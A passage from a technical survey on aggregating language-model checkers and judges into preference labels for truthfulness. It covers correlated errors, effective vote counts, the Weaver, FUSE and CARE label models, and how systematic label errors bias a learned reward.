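Researchers can also train probes on the results of consistency checks. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions semantic entropy probes, a substitute for semantic entropy designed to use less compute. A panel that included both would largely count one source twice.

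### Features that are easier to detect than truth

Unsupervised methods look for a property that divides responses into two groups, and truth may not be the most prominent such property. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods that get true-or-false verdicts from a model without labels for the task, including contrast-consistent search, prompts whose examples carried the model's own earlier labels, and probes trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tested PCA probes, which use the direction along which the activations for opposite answers differ most.

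One dataset closely resembled preference pairs. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a school maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. They then added a sentence attributing the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and changing the tense of a random solution changed it by less than two. The professor's opinion was probably more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense.

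In another dataset, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. For every method except ensembles of PCA probes, the verdicts matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. This was true even of the probes trained on true and false statements about numbers. The test favored the unsupervised probes, because the researchers took whichever end of each probe's scale scored better to mean "true".

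Canavan and colleagues hoped that ensembles would solve the problem, but no ensemble coped reliably with all the misleading features. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA components. One version added probes one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the items, and −1 otherwise. Another gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy labelled statements. The PCA ensembles did avoid the political error. PCA components are perpendicular to one another, so they probably pick up more varied properties than random probes do. If most of the probes in a panel respond to the professor's opinion, weighting them by consensus will reinforce the opinion's influence.

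Sources can also agree when there is no fact to agree about. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with statements of political values, which are neither true nor false, and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. Every method that used no labels for this task gave the political statements roughly as extreme scores as the maths solutions. A developer who mistakes such agreement for accuracy may keep pairs that have no correct label.

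Image captions provide a clear example of several detectors relying on one irrelevant feature. Models tend to mention imaginary objects late in a caption. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a word's position alone detected such objects with an average AUROC of 0.797 across six models, compared with 0.813 for the best detector. On one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of four detectors that read internal activity correlated at 0.70 or more with position and at 0.69 or more with one another.

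To test whether the detectors depended on an object's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before the object or replaced them with uninformative text of similar purpose. The comparison showed that position accounted for about 93% of the drop in one detector's scores and about 98% in another's. When a prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, imaginary objects appeared earlier in the captions, and the performance of these two detectors fell almost to chance. A developer who saw only that they agreed on ordinary captions would have overestimated both.

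### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

To measure shared error, researchers need items with known answers. For each source, they mark every item as right or wrong, and then calculate the correlation φ between the marks of two sources. If the sources have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share p₁₂ of items, then

φ = (p₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂) )

In the changed example, φ between the probe and the consistency check is 0.09 / 0.183 = 0.49. Both have zero correlation with the retrieval check, so the average φ across the three pairs is 0.16.

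The effective number of votes uses this average to express how much independent evidence a panel provides. An average of correlated votes fluctuates more than an average of the same number of independent ones. For k sources with equally variable errors and an average correlation φ̄, the number of independent votes that would fluctuate as much is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄)

n_eff equals k when φ̄ is zero and 1 when all the sources make identical errors. If the average correlation stays the same, adding more sources cannot raise n_eff above 1/φ̄. The three sources in the changed example have about 2.3 effective votes.

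Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven companies. In the main test, on the MNLI dataset, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' average correlation was 0.391, which gave them 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

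Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. The table compares this prediction with the actual results on MNLI and three more datasets. SNLI uses the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two responses.

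| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the majority vote fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and on three datasets it did worse than the best judge, though a developer without labels would not know which judge was best. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

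Part of any correlation between sources' errors comes from difficulty, since hard items are hard for every source. In the earlier example, where each source was right on 95% of well-known facts and 65% of obscure ones, mixing the two kinds of fact produces a correlation of 0.14, even though errors are independent within each half. Kohli's simulation accounted for difficulty by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is difficult for a model.

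Some of the judges' shared errors on MNLI may be reasonable minority views, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers and is the test closest to labelling preference pairs. On that test, the judges also shared a bias towards whichever response came first, despite a warning in the prompt.

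Standard ways of combining votes closed little of the gap. On MNLI, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, worse than a plain majority vote. On AlphaNLI, it was right on 89.5% and closed about 11% of the gap, the best stable result on any dataset. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. Kohli also tried weights based on the measured correlations. These closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

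Kohli concludes that the judges are the bottleneck, not the method of combining them. The results support that for this panel, but the effective number of votes doesn't show how the correlation is distributed among the sources, which matters for a label model. If three sources were each 80% accurate and each pair had a correlation of 0.391, the triplet formula would estimate all three accuracies at 89%. The label model would be overconfident, but it would still weight the sources correctly relative to one another. The three sources in the changed example have slightly more effective votes than Kohli's nine judges, but the label model ranks them in the wrong order because only two of them share errors.

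A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, built from different models and prompts, that checks automatically generated labels for e-commerce data. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

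Choosing models from different companies reduces shared error less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm (71 models) and 42% of the time on a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models). Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13% respectively.

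Models could agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, or because a mistake in the answer key makes good models appear to share an error. The differences between models are more informative. When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, had the same architecture. They also agreed more often if both had high overall accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Replacing the judges in a panel with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

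In the same study, Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the one supplying the answers, particularly those from the same company. Wrong answers counted as correct when both models gave them. A language-model judge that labels preference pairs can err in the same way when it shares a misconception with the policy.

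A panel of models can perform poorly for reasons other than shared errors. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, asked six open models to find errors in 800 real chatbot responses. The best model, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 score of 63.9, while majority votes among three groups of models scored 62.7, 61.2 and 58.9. Ren and colleagues suspect correlated errors but did not measure them. The groups also included models that scored only about 51 or 52, and a plain majority vote can do worse than its best voter even when errors are independent, as it did in Ai and colleagues' simulation.

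### Panels that mix different kinds of source

Kohli, Kim et al. and Ren et al. all compared different models doing the same task, and *SynthAVE* varied only the models and the prompts. Their results may be too pessimistic for a panel of a probe, a consistency check and a retrieval check, because these use different evidence. The few studies that have combined different kinds of source did so in other settings.

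The lowest correlations come from *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for mistakes in database benchmarks. Each benchmark item pairs a question with a reference query in the database language SQL, and many of these queries are wrong. *SALUS* has four language models write their own queries, then applies 43 labelling rules of three kinds, which compare the queries' results, their structure, and their fit with the wording of the question. One further rule summarises the others. The votes of two rules of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.567, compared with 0.081 for rules of different kinds.

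The correlation of 0.081 is less reassuring than it looks because it is between the sources' votes, not their errors. Accurate sources have correlated votes because they all track the truth. If the two classes are equally common, two sources that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would have a vote correlation of 0.36. With an accuracy of about 64%, the correlation would be 0.081. So the correlation could be low partly because many of the rules were weak.

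Removing rules and retesting the system gives better evidence. On 298 items with hand-checked labels, the full system had an F1 score of 0.919. It scored 0.876 without the structural rules and 0.883 without the rules that compared results, but only 0.647 without both. The system therefore needed at least one kind of rule, and either kind could largely make up for the loss of the other. The label model's combined votes alone scored 0.890, the same as a majority vote of the four language models, so the improvement to 0.919 on these items came from a later stage that learned which model to trust for each type of query.

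Mixing the rules also did not remove errors in material they all used. Zhou and colleagues caught 127 of 134 plain mistakes in the reference queries, but only four of seven cases where the database contained inconsistent records. All four language models ran their queries on the same faulty data, so their results differed little. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the problem also applies to retrieval checks that search the same inaccurate pages.

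A combination of different signals from one model can look better than it is. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) computed 31 features from the output of Mistral-7B, including semantic entropy, token probabilities, and the agreement between a direct answer and one reached by step-by-step reasoning, and combined them with a classifier trained on labelled examples from seven datasets. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the best single feature. But its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 when it was trained and tested within one dataset at a time.

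The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% in one dataset to 85% in another, so a classifier could do well on the pooled data partly by recognising the type of question. Training on single datasets also left it with fewer examples, which may explain some of the drop. For preference pairs, the lower single-dataset figures are the better guide, because both responses answer the same question. The classifier scored only 0.56 on a dataset with many unanswerable questions. Mistral-7B usually invented answers to these without showing uncertainty, so combining more measures of uncertainty could not help much.

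Pawar and colleagues combined semantic entropy with token probabilities, and the benefit varied by model. For GPT-4.1-mini, a classifier trained on both kinds of signal did best on four of seven datasets. For GPT-5.4, methods using only one kind did best on four of the seven. The datasets had at most 200 examples each, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

The image-caption study by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the variety of detectors matters more than their number. They trained a series of classifiers on 5,000 labelled images for LLaVA-1.5-13B, starting with word position and adding one group of detectors at a time. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.23 for random guessing.

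| Detectors in the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Word position and two attention-based detectors that depend on it | 0.53 |
| Adding two detectors that depend on position less | 0.61 |
| Adding a detector that compares each word with the image and ignores position | 0.66 |
| Adding two measures based on output probabilities | 0.71 |

The two attention-based detectors added nothing useful beyond position, although they were among the strongest detectors when tested alone. The output probabilities were the weakest detectors alone but still raised the score by 0.05. The classifier learned its weights from true labels, so it could give redundant detectors little weight. A label model that assumed independence would probably have given them a lot of weight because they agreed with one another.

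None of these studies reports how often a probe, a consistency check and a retrieval check are wrong on the same response pairs. The probe and the consistency check are the most likely to share errors because both depend on what one model has learned. The 15% overlap in the changed example is invented, but its correlation of 0.49 is within the 0.16 to 0.60 range that Kohli measured between pairs of language models.

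## Do label models beat simple averaging on language-model checkers?

The simplest way to combine several checkers is to put their scores on a common scale and average them. Averaging needs no labels or accuracy estimates, so a label model is worth using only if it performs better. In the example with shared errors, the label model did worse than a majority vote, which is as simple as averaging. Three recent systems, Weaver, FUSE and CARE, apply label models to real panels of reward models and language-model judges, and each handles shared errors differently.

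In the tests of Weaver and FUSE, a model writes 50 or 100 responses to each question, the system picks the response it rates highest, and the score is the share of questions on which that response is correct.

### Weaver: drop weak checkers, then match agreement rates

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver in June 2025 from 33 openly available reward models and judges. It works in five steps:

1. Rescale each checker's scores to run from 0 to 1.
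2. Turn the scores into votes, using a threshold chosen on a labelled 1% of the questions, typically five to ten of them.
3. Drop checkers that give nearly everything the same vote. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, for example, Weaver drops any checker that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
4. Estimate each remaining checker's sensitivity and specificity from the votes.
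5. Calculate the probability that each response is correct, assuming independent errors, and pick the response with the highest probability.

Step 4 is a form of moment matching. Let π be the share of correct responses, which the labelled 1% supplies, and let s and t be a checker's sensitivity and specificity. If two checkers i and j err independently, then

P(i accepts) = π sᵢ + (1 − π)(1 − tᵢ)

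P(i and j both accept) = π sᵢ sⱼ + (1 − π)(1 − tᵢ)(1 − tⱼ)

Suppose 70% of responses are correct and two checkers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Each checker should accept 68% of responses, and 49.6% of responses should be accepted by both. Weaver adjusts all the sensitivities and specificities until the predicted rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. With 33 checkers, there are 528 pairs whose joint acceptance rates need to be matched.

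In one comparison, dropping checkers with extreme acceptance rates raised Weaver's average accuracy to 85.2%, from 79.4% with every checker included. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

The main test used 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model's first response was right 68.4% of the time, Weaver's choice 87.7%, and a perfect choice would have been right 91.9% of the time. Picking the most common answer scored 72.2%. The paper calls this majority voting, but it counts responses instead of checkers' votes, so it is a consistency check. Averaging scored 69.1%, which would put Weaver 18.6 points ahead.

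That comparison favors Weaver, because the average covered only the ten reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench, while Weaver could use all 33 checkers. Lee and colleagues later ran both methods on the same checkers and responses, and corrected several of Weaver's published figures. On the same four sets of questions, averaging scored 82.4% and Weaver scored 85.7%. Weaver's weights therefore added about three points, and most of the original gain came from having more and different checkers.

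Saad-Falcon and colleagues also learned weights from full labels. The best weights beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points, though they were fitted using the correct answers to the test questions. A logistic regression, which learns one weight per checker from labels, scored 97.2% on the mathematics set MATH500 and 92.0% on the general-knowledge set MMLU Pro, compared with 93.4% and 90.2% for Weaver. But Weaver did better on college-level questions, scoring 94.9% to the regression's 90.4%. When the regression used votes instead of raw scores, it lost 2.9 to 6.4 points. Some of Weaver's shortfall may come from turning scores into votes, which discards how confident each checker was.

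Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, tried Weaver on a very different task. GPT-5.4 wrote their checkers, which were short programs that tested whether a room plan or a poster matched its description. With about ten labelled layouts, Weaver generally beat a majority vote, a logistic regression and the best single program. It failed when it dropped only programs with extreme acceptance rates, so Zhang and colleagues also removed programs that performed badly on the labelled layouts.

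### FUSE: measure dependence without labels

Checkers can have a low average correlation without being independent, because positive and negative correlations cancel out when averaged. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between their checkers' scores. Lee and colleagues looked at correct and incorrect responses separately and found large correlations between reward models, some positive and some negative. On the same data, the older spectral method of Jaffe and colleagues, which assumes independence, did worse than plain averaging in seven of ten settings.

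FUSE, from April 2026, starts with a test of independence that needs no labels. It uses two quantities from the earlier calculations: the covariance Σ₁₂ between the votes of two checkers, and the third moment T₁₂₃ of the votes of three. If the three checkers err independently, dividing one by the other cancels everything to do with checkers 1 and 2:

T₁₂₃ / Σ₁₂ = (−2b(1 − b²) J₁J₂J₃) / ((1 − b²) J₁J₂) = −2b J₃

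Here b is the class imbalance and J is Youden's J. The ratio depends only on checker 3, so it should be the same whichever two partners are used. FUSE calculates the ratio for many pairs of partners and measures how much it varies. If it varies a lot, this shows that some of the errors are dependent.

Suppose the sources in the running example judge single responses, 80% of which are true, so b is 0.6. The retrieval check's J is 0.7, so its ratio should be −1.2 × 0.7 = −0.84 whichever two sources are its partners. If the probe and the consistency check are both wrong on 15% of the responses in each class instead of 6%, their covariance rises from 0.15 to 0.51 while the third moment stays the same, so the ratio with those two as partners shrinks to −0.25. If a fourth, independent source replaces either of them, the ratio is still −0.84.

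FUSE then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a threshold for each checker so that the ratios vary as little as possible. A threshold cannot remove a shared bias from the scores, but at some thresholds the bias probably changes fewer votes.
2. Estimate each checker's sensitivity and specificity with the third-moment method, and drop checkers that seem to be worse than chance.
3. For every set of three checkers, calculate the probability that a response is correct. Average these probabilities over all the sets to get a provisional label, called a pseudo-label.
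4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the pseudo-labels from the checkers' original scores, and pick the response it rates highest.

Because FUSE works with three checkers at a time, it never has to assume that all of them are jointly independent. The regression in step 4 also recovers some of the information that the thresholds discarded.

The independence test cannot detect dependent errors in preference data if sources score responses separately and a coin toss decides which response is A. Swapping the two responses reverses every vote, so the coin toss makes all the third moments zero, however strongly the errors depend on each other. A developer who wants to use the test would need to apply it to votes on single responses.

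The table compares the methods on the same responses and checkers. Lee and colleagues gave labels for 5% of the questions to Weaver and none to FUSE. The top two rows are averages over five sets of questions.

| Test | First response | Averaging | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B responses | 63.1% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 8B responses | 43.4% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Mixed questions, 70B responses | 64.0% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
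| Mixed questions, 8B responses | 40.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Contest mathematics | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

FUSE beat averaging by 0.4 to 8.7 points in all ten settings covered by the top two rows. It also beat three other label-free methods in every setting: Dawid–Skene, a version of the spectral method that allows for dependent classifiers, and a model that treats the scores as correlated and normally distributed.

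Weaver did worse than averaging when the questions came from several question sets. It fits one set of weights for all questions, but a checker that is good at mathematics may be poor at biology. FUSE can fit separate weights for each question, but this requires many responses to the same question, and preference datasets often have only a few. A developer could instead use FUSE on responses pooled from many prompts, but would lose some of the advantage of separate weights.

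Seven models checked responses that Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Averaging the checkers' scores did slightly worse than taking the first response. FUSE did 2.2 points better than the first response, a gain of only about 14 of the 649 questions. Four of the stronger checkers, three from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, had positively correlated scores even when only correct responses or only incorrect responses were compared.

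On the contest mathematics questions, averaging tied with FUSE and beat Weaver by about two questions out of 123. The nine checkers were similarly accurate, and their scores were only weakly correlated within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. In that case, the best weights are almost equal, so estimating them adds noise with little benefit. Together, the tests suggest that a label model is most useful when the checkers vary widely in accuracy.

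### CARE: treat shared biases as hidden factors

Weaver and FUSE have one hidden variable, the correctness of the response. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as depending on the response's hidden quality and on hidden confounders, which are features such as length that influence several judges but aren't part of quality. Individual judges can also be linked directly, as two versions of the same model might be.

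CARE separates these influences using the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix. An entry in this matrix shows how far two judges' scores are related once the scores of all the other judges are fixed. CARE splits it into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S contains the direct links between judges. It should be sparse (mostly zeros), because few judges should be linked. L contains the influence of the hidden factors. It should have low rank, meaning that a few lists of numbers, one per factor, can describe the whole table. The table of vote products in the running example had rank one, apart from its diagonal, because truth was the only hidden factor. CARE looks for the S and L that best fit the data, with penalties for adding links or factors.

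Earlier weak-supervision research tried to learn which sources depend on each other. In 2019, Paroma Varma and colleagues used a similar split into sparse and low-rank parts. In 2021, Salva Rühling Cachay and colleagues trained the label model and the final classifier together. Zhao and colleagues report that this worked better than training them separately when sources were dependent.

Favoring explanations with few links can settle some of the ambiguity in the earlier four-source example, where either the probe and the consistency check shared errors or the retrieval check and the fourth source did. Suppose the developer adds a fifth source that errs independently. A single link between the probe and the consistency check still explains the votes. The alternative now needs three, because the retrieval check, the fourth source and the fifth source must all be linked to one another. A method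 that favors few links therefore finds the right explanation.

The same preference misleads when most of the panel shares errors. If three of the five sources examine one model and share its mistakes, the true explanation needs three links, while a false one needs only one, between the two independent sources. The method would then rely on the wrong three sources. A truthfulness panel with two probes, a consistency check and two retrieval checks could easily have this structure.

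After the split, CARE has two ways to estimate quality. The simpler one, CARE-SVD, assumes that the strongest factor in L is quality and weights each judge by how strongly that factor influences it.

The other, CARE-Tensor, uses S to divide the judges into three groups with almost no links between them. Suppose quality q and one confounder c can each be 0 or 1. There are then four types of response, for example good and long, good and short, bad and long, and bad and short. For one judge from each group, the average product of their scores is

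E[xᵢ xⱼ xₖ] = Σ π(q,c) μᵢ(q,c) μⱼ(q,c) μₖ(q,c)

where the sum runs over the four types, π is the share of responses of each type, and μ is a judge's average score for that type. These averages form a table with three dimensions, called a tensor. A two-dimensional table can usually be split into factors in many ways, but a three-dimensional one usually has only one solution, so CARE can recover the shares and the average scores. It then calculates the probability of each type for a given response and adds up the probabilities of the types with high quality.

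Finding groups without links is important. In a simulation with 12 judges, dividing them at random produced more than ten times as much error in the estimated averages as dividing them according to the estimated links.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 language models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Six of the datasets required scores, such as ratings of an answer's helpfulness. CARE-SVD had the smallest error on all six, between 5% and 33% lower than averaging. The largest reduction that the paper highlights, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Relative to averaging, the reduction on that dataset was 9%.

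The other six datasets required a choice between two labels or two responses. The table shows accuracy on these.

| Dataset | Averaging | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
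| Stanford Human Preferences | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene, which assumes independence, beat averaging on only two of the six datasets and fell about 17 points behind on two others. CARE-SVD beat averaging on three, and CARE-Tensor beat it on all six, by 5.5 points on average. These gains are not entirely label-free, because the researchers chose the strength of CARE's penalties using a labelled 15% of each dataset. The methods were scored against human preferences or ratings, so the results do not show that CARE can judge factual accuracy.

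In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave judges six kinds of worthless answers, each little more than a punctuation mark or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority of judges accepted 44% to 67% of these answers as correct, depending on the kind. CARE-Tensor accepted none of the answers for two kinds, but still accepted 37% to 50% for the other four kinds. It can therefore correct some mistakes that most judges make, but not reliably.

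### What if the strongest shared factor is a misconception?

CARE finds factors but does not determine what each one represents. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality, on the assumption that quality should influence every judge, while a confounder should be weaker or affect only some of them.

Zhao and colleagues checked this rule on their six scoring datasets by trying every factor. The strongest factor gave the smallest error on all six, although on two of them it was the only usable one. They also added two artificial judges to a panel, including one that scored answers by length. CARE assigned length to a separate factor, which strongly influenced that judge and one small language model but hardly any of the other judges.

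Length is a fairly easy case, since only a few judges in that panel depended on it. The same experiment included two human raters, whose weights on the supposed quality factor were 0.34, compared with 0.80 for the highest-weighted language model. The noise in human ratings would lower their weights, but the factor may also partly represent whatever the language models agree on.

The paper also derives how far a label model can go wrong if it leaves out the confounders. Let δ be the strength of the quality factor and ε the combined strength of the confounders. As long as ε is at most half of δ,

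distance between the estimated and true directions of quality ≤ 2ε / δ

Both directions are lists of judge weights, scaled to length 1. If the confounders are a quarter as strong as quality, the distance between them is at most 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. If the confounders are half as strong, the distance can reach 1, which corresponds to 60 degrees. The theorem gives no guarantee for stronger confounders.

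Adding confounders to the model removes this bias only if CARE identifies the quality factor correctly. When quality and a confounder influence the judges in unrelated patterns, the strongest direction in L is exactly whichever of the two is stronger. CARE-SVD would therefore switch from the right weights to useless ones once the confounder became even slightly stronger than quality.

Zhao and colleagues simulated this situation with three groups of 12 judges. In each group, three judges responded only to quality, eight only to the confounder, and one to both. As the confounder became stronger, averaging, the older label models and CARE-SVD all fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers supplied the correct groups of judges and used labelled data to decide which of the recovered types had high quality.

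A misconception could be this kind of confounder. Suppose the two hidden factors are the truth of a claim and how often people repeat it. Language models trained on similar text would probably all respond to repetition, so it would have the broad influence that CARE assumes quality has. CARE-Tensor might correctly recover four types of claim: true and common, true and obscure, false and common, and false and obscure. But if repetition were the stronger factor, the default rule would label both common types as high quality, so a common falsehood would rank above an obscure truth.

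Truth and repetition are also correlated, since most widely repeated claims are true. The theory behind CARE-SVD assumes independent factors, so the strongest direction the method finds could be a blend of the two. CARE-Tensor allows for correlated factors but still needs a rule for identifying which one is truth. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives to the default rule. The first, preferring the factor that influences judges most evenly, would not help here, because repetition might influence them just as evenly. The second, comparing the factors with a few human-rated examples, could help if the examples include popular falsehoods and obscure truths.

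Canavan and colleagues' tests with political statements are already some evidence that the strongest factor is not always truth.

### Why votes cannot expose an error that every source shares

CARE can separate truth from repetition only if some sources respond to truth independently of repetition, because otherwise the votes contain no information that distinguishes the two.

The running example shows why. Suppose the three sources respond to popular belief instead of the truth. Popular belief favours the more truthful response in 80% of pairs, and each source agrees with popular belief as often as it agreed with the truth in the original example. Apart from this shared dependence on popular belief, their errors are independent.

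| Source | Agrees with popular belief | True accuracy | Label model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Consistency check | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Retrieval check | 85% | 71% | 85% |

Every combination of votes is exactly as common as it was when the sources tracked the truth, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same labels and confidence in both cases. The label model would assign 98.1% confidence to its labels for unanimous pairs, but only 79% of those labels would be right. Adding more sources of this type would bring the labels closer to popular belief, so label accuracy could never exceed 80%.

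FUSE's independence test does not help either. For votes on single responses, the sources are independent given popular belief, so the ratios would be constant and the test would find no problem.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, September 2025) describes a method that makes no assumptions about independence. It relies on the fact that when two judges give different verdicts on the same item, at least one is wrong. If two sources disagree on a share d of pairs, their error rates must therefore add up to at least d. In the running example, the probe and the consistency check disagree on 38% of pairs, so at least one of them is wrong on 19% or more. If the developer requires both to be at least 85% accurate, at least one must fail that requirement, but the disagreement rate doesn't show which.

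With more than two possible verdicts, the method considers every possible number of correct answers of each type. It raises an alarm if none of these would let all the judges reach the required accuracy. Such an alarm can't be false, even if the judges' errors are correlated.

The paper's general method is sound, but its own example is less convincing. From 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, the paper concludes that GPT-4 and a panel of researchers cannot both be right more than half the time on each of the three verdicts, "A", "B" and "tie". The published counts do not support this. Both judges could meet that standard if the correct verdicts were five for A, fifteen for B and five ties, so the example should not have triggered an alarm.

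Agreement among the judges, however, does not prove that they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the method cannot detect when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the votes.

### How the results fit together

The label models usually beat averaging in these tests, but by much less than the largest published figures suggest.

| System | How it deals with shared errors | Labels used | Compared with averaging |
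|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | Drops checkers with extreme acceptance rates, then assumes independence | 1% to 5% of questions | About 4 points better on separate sets of questions, worse on mixed questions |
| FUSE | Chooses thresholds that reduce measurable dependence | None | About 4 points better on separate sets, equal on contest mathematics |
| CARE-Tensor | Includes a shared bias in the model | 15% of the data, to choose settings | 5.5 points better on average over six datasets |

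The last row is not directly comparable with the others because CARE classified items and compared responses, while Weaver and FUSE each picked one response out of many.

CARE's gains are compatible with Kohli's study of nine judges, in which better ways of combining votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli tested Dawid–Skene, which did poorly in both studies, and weights based on measured accuracies or correlations, but not a model with hidden confounders. Kohli also compared results with the accuracy that nine independent judges would have reached, a much higher standard than averaging. A method could gain five points over averaging and still be far from that standard, with most of the lost accuracy unrecovered. CARE's judges were also small models of very uneven quality, which gives any weighting method more to correct. Running CARE on Kohli's votes would be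 a fairer comparison.

None of these experiments trained a policy on the combined labels. In the closest one, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a checker with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's probabilities. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy, so a small reward model can probably learn a label model's output, presumably including any errors that the original checkers shared. But the checker only chose among finished responses, so these tests don't measure what happens when a policy in training changes its responses to suit the checker.

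## When do label errors bias the learned reward?

Reward models and policies both generalise from their labels, so if many responses of one kind are mislabelled in the same way, that error becomes part of the reward. The damage depends more on what the wrong labels have in common than on how many there are.

Label errors are random if, given the true label, they are equally likely whatever the prompt and responses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models such errors by flipping each label with the same probability. Errors are systematic if they are more likely for some kinds of response, such as long ones or ones that repeat a common belief.

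### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model sees only two features of a response. T is 1 if the response is truthful and 0 if not, and B is 1 if it matches common belief and 0 if not. The reward is

r = w_T · T + w_B · B

Each pair has one truthful response and one false response, and exactly one of the two matches common belief. In half the pairs, the truthful response matches common belief and leads by w_T + w_B. In the other half, the false response matches common belief, and the truthful response leads by w_T − w_B.

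With enough pairs, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula makes the predicted win rate for each kind of pair equal the rate in the labels. If errors are random and 70% of labels are correct, then

σ(w_T + w_B) = 0.70 and σ(w_T − w_B) = 0.70

Both gaps equal ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, so w_T is 0.85 and w_B is zero. The errors shrink the reward for truth but add nothing else to it.

Now suppose the labels are 95% correct when the truth is popular and 45% correct when it isn't. The average is still 70%, but the two equations become

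w_T + w_B = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

w_T − w_B = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20

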